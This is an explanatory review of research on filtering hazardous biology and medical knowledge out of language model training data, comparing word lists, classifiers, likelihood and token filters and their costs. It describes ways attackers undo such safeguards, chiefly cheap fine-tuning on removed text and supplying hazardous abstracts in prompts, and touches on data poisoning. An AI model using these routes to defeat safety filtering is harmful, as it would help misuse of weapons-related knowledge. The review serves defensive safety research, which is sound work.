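Researchers have already used word lists and trained classifiers to keep technical knowledge out of language models. A likelihood filter would be worth using instead only if it removed as much hazardous knowledge without taking more compute or discarding more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on biology. Their filter removed a lot of harmless text but still worked well by several measures.

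### A word list followed by a classifier

The first stage checks each web document against O'Brien and colleagues' list of technical terms, which clears more than nine-tenths of the documents with almost no compute. The developer can then discard the flagged documents or have a classifier review them.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters and reads text in both directions. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 documents, including 15,231 papers that experts had labeled as hazardous for WMDP and 59,041 harmless documents, many of them general biology papers. They also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on journal papers might miss the same facts in another form. Another model labeled about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged.

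The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this threshold is so low, the classifier clears a document only when it is nearly certain that the document is not hazardous.

The pipeline took about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the compute used to train one model. Roughly half of this went into generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25%.

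A likelihood filter could replace the classifier in this second stage. A canary model and a base model, each the size of the classifier, could score the same flagged documents using about 0.5% of the training compute. Chen and colleagues ruled out running a large model over a whole corpus, but that objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the models would score only the documents flagged by a word list.

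### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science and more instruction-following examples. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

The table gives scores on their two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, one without the most guessable questions and one that hides the answer choices. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

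| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | WMDP biology, choices shown | WMDP biology, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |

The filtered models do little better than guessing when the answer choices are hidden, but when the choices are shown, even the lowest-scoring one beats guessing by 9 points, half the unfiltered model's margin of 18. Some of that margin may come from shortcuts left in the questions, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three of their test models could answer it from the choices alone.

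They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice tests. Further training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised both the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The classifier made the filter more precise without making it much less effective. It cut the share of documents removed in the final stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Models trained on data filtered with the word list alone scored about the same on WMDP as models trained on data filtered with the classifier in both stages. The documents that the classifier cleared therefore probably added little to the models' knowledge of what WMDP tests.

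O'Brien and colleagues trained another model with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, but they left that model out of their main tests.

General knowledge held up well. The average over four general benchmarks rose from 56.05% to 57.88% when the word list filtered the main training stage and the classifier filtered the final one. Most of that rise came from a single test, LAMBADA, so it may be noise. O'Brien plots the high-school and college biology scores without giving exact numbers, and describes the loss as not notable.

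### Fine-tuning and information in the prompt

Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so a safeguard for such a model has to survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazardous papers supplied with WMDP for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

By comparison, circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, failed much sooner. Even fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats made it fail.

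Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the compute for one full fine-tuning run would cost about $50 today, and conclude that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. That conclusion goes further than the original experiment, where the fine-tuned models had still not caught up. Good training text may be harder to get than compute. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and that real weapons text would probably take more expertise.

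Filtering gives little protection when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when each prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put an abstract in the prompt.

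A model with a search tool can find hazardous text that was filtered from its training data. The original paper played this down, arguing that a person with the same tool wouldn't need the model. O'Brien has since called that a mistake of the chatbot era, because AI agents now give a lot of help even to people who could do the work themselves. A better scorer, likelihood-based or not, wouldn't solve this problem.

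### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, would have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to detect any loss.

They filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens in a document but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

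They report the result as a compute slowdown, $C/C'$, where $C$ is the number of operations used to train the filtered model and $C'$ is the number an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered model on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute.

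The figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model. Training text increased in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, but the models still span a factor of only about 900 in compute. Other tests also show a large effect. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect.

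When a mostly harmless page has one medical passage, a token filter can remove just that passage, while a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the passage. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods using 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. When both methods worsened medical predictions by the same amount, token filtering worsened biology predictions less.

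Some biology was lost all the same. The token-filtered models did slightly worse on MMLU's biology questions and no worse on other subjects. A more sensitive measurement suggests that the loss is larger than this. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained similar models with both kinds of filtering and measured the loss on the text of the correct answers, which can change even when accuracy doesn't. These are the increases relative to no filtering, for models of 1.03 billion parameters:

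| Filtering method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Both filters damaged knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine. Token filtering removed much more medical knowledge, but at these settings it was no more selective. Both filters removed a fifth of all tokens, so a milder filter might be more selective.

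### Why a classifier can see what a loss cannot

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed labels for millions of tokens. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They applied it to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and had another language model pick out the features related to medicine, of which there were about 600.

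A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated any of them, even weakly, and the procedure repeated this step until it added no more tokens. The aim was to label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

Running Gemma 2 over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a smaller classifier. They pretrained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A linear probe then converts the models' combined internal state at each token into a medical score by taking a weighted sum.

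Rathi and Radford's best classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on educational web pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model. They conclude that small models trained for the task beat larger general ones, partly because biomedical training text gives them more useful representations. Their results give little support to that explanation, since adding biomedical papers to the pretraining text lowered the F1 from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages and raised it from 0.830 to 0.834 on their other test set. The largest single gain on web pages came from switching to a pair of models that read in opposite directions.

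The probe and the loss can both come from the same model, but they use different information. Simplifying a little, let $h$ be the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and let $u_v$ be the vector that the model has learned for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. The loss on the actual next token $t$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

while the probe's score is

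$$w \cdot h + b$$

The loss measures only how strongly the internal state favored the token that came next. Nothing in ordinary pretraining makes the loss differ between hazardous and harmless text. The probe learns its weights $w$ and constant $b$ from labeled examples of both kinds, so it can use whatever part of $h$ distinguishes them.

A model might give the word "virus" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.2, both in an article about computer security and in one about influenza. But its internal state after the word has to differ between the two articles, because it predicts different words next. A probe can use this difference even though the loss on "virus" is the same.

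Similarly, in the earlier example of a hazardous paper, 950 of the 1,000 tokens could have come from a harmless paper, and each of them raises the canary model's score for the paper. A classifier also trained on harmless papers would learn that these tokens aren't evidence of hazard. With the right-to-left model, a sentence's score can also depend on the text after it.

A probe can only find distinctions that the underlying model represents. Even a small model can recognize a subject as broad as medicine, but it may not know enough to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology. A developer with a canary model could easily compare a probe with likelihood pruning, because the run that computes the losses also produces the internal states the probe needs. The only substantial extra work would be labeling examples.

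Those labels could be fairly rough. Rathi and Radford also had a language model label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text that contained it. Token filters trained on these labels were only slightly worse. This matters for weapons-related text because experts can label papers as hazardous or harmless, but could hardly label millions of individual words.

### How much a filter can afford to miss

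Even a good classifier lets some of the target text through, and it isn't clear how much is too much. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their labels on 11% of tokens. To imitate worse classifiers, they randomly reversed a fraction $r$ of its decisions, which gives an error rate of

$$0.11(1-r) + 0.89r$$

Reversing 5% of the decisions, for example, raised the error rate to about 15%. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first few added errors, then leveled off as the classifier got worse.

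Random errors are probably a harsh test, because they let through a little text about every medical topic. A real classifier tends to make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so it might block one topic almost completely and miss another. This could be an improvement for general medical knowledge, but it could be worse for weapons if the classifier misses the topic an attacker cares about.

A developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. The classifier then catches more of the targeted text but also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked in models of up to 521 million parameters. The larger models learned much of the general material from the remaining text, while their medical predictions stayed poor. However, at any given size, heavier filtering made the models worse at general text.

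Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directly controlled how many documents the filter missed. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, after removing all but a chosen share of the Spanish stories. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. People often cite this effect to argue that filters need nearly perfect recall.

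But even 1% of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens (a fifth was 144 million), mostly in simple sentences that reused the same words and grammar. If a corpus has 1,000 hazardous papers and a filter misses 1% of them, ten papers remain. The model may not learn much from reading each one once, but an attacker may need only one of them. The stories show that a model can pick up a language from what a good filter misses, but we can't infer from them how many papers it takes to learn a laboratory technique.

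Shilov and colleagues also tested a method that tolerates missed documents better. Like the removable modules that Anthropic has explored, it confines what the model learns from labeled Spanish text to a small set of reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabeled Spanish stories also tend to affect mainly the reserved parameters, because those parameters already handle Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabeled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it normally would from about 1 million. The method would therefore make a scorer with mediocre recall more useful, including one based on likelihood. In a separate test on Wikipedia, it slowed general learning by about 5%.

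Glarou and Jaggi instead put the discarded documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. They then count how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. For models of 1.03 billion parameters, the results were:

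| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

A hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is far less than the 305 million that failed to restore O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the two attacks had different goals. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on knowing how such papers are written, which a model can probably learn from a small sample, while answering WMDP questions takes specific facts. A model's loss on a collection of papers may therefore recover long before its knowledge does.

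Suppression also requires a different kind of accuracy from the scorer than removal does. The top-ranked documents must be relevant, but missing a relevant document matters less. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-scoring documents until they had discarded 20% of the tokens, but used only the top 5% for suppression. Likelihood ratios have so far worked best for this kind of task, where the goal is to pick out a small amount of clearly relevant text from a large corpus.

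### Filtering with almost perfect labels

Researchers who study filtering on protein data avoid most of the labeling problem, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of some models, and for others they also removed close relatives of those proteins.

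One test compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others. The effect varied widely between viruses, with the correlation falling by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The losses were generally largest for the viruses that the unfiltered models had learned most about. An accurate filter can therefore have little effect on a particular virus that worries the developer.

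Accurate labels didn't make the filter hard to undo either. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences brought it back to the unfiltered level for at most about $80 of computing time. An attacker would need those sequences, but could get most of them from public databases.

### Whether filtering works better on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite, citing research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stays about the same as models grow. If harmful knowledge works the same way, a larger model trained on a larger corpus would need a more accurate filter.

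These views may both be right, because the experiments that favor filtering measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The widening gap makes the filter look better, even though the filtered model also improved. For misuse, the filtered model's ability matters more than the size of the gap.

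None of these language models had more than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as an open question, and adds that models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. A good enough model might then use text that was rightly kept to reconstruct part of what the filter removed.

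### The dispute over precision

People who work on filtering disagree about whether it can remove enough dangerous knowledge without removing a lot of ordinary science. Anthropic staff who work on misuse looked into filtering out chemical and biological weapons knowledge and decided it wasn't the right safeguard. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities, and broader filtering gave mixed results. They think an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. They also expect filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

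According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering out whole fields of science seems to produce lasting safeguards, while filtering out narrower topics does not. But a broader filter doesn't always add much protection. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed either the biology articles alone or those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. An attacker needed 85 million tokens of biology to undo the narrow filter and 92 million to undo the broad one.

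O'Brien replies that Anthropic's account leaves out the details needed to judge it: how elaborate the filters were, whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from neighboring fields, whether the tests resembled exams or real laboratory work, and whether anyone ran the full experiments or only extrapolated from simpler ones. Replacement matters because O'Brien's team found that replacing the flagged documents with more general biology repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The team was also surprised by how little harm came from removing about a tenth of the training data, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

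These results are good evidence that imprecise filtering can leave general performance nearly intact, but weaker evidence that precise filtering is possible. The filter discarded pages about basketball and oil prices, yet scores on general benchmarks hardly fell. They might hardly fall if the model lost specialist virology knowledge, either. Anthropic's staff also wanted a harder assurance, that a far more capable model with access to tools couldn't help build a weapon, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a 6.9-billion-parameter model could answer factual questions.

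Precision would matter less if specialists could use a separate model. O'Brien, like Rathi and Radford, suggests giving them a copy trained further on the removed text. A developer could then accept many false alarms to get high recall. A likelihood filter might be good enough for this, but nobody has yet measured its recall on real weapons-related text.
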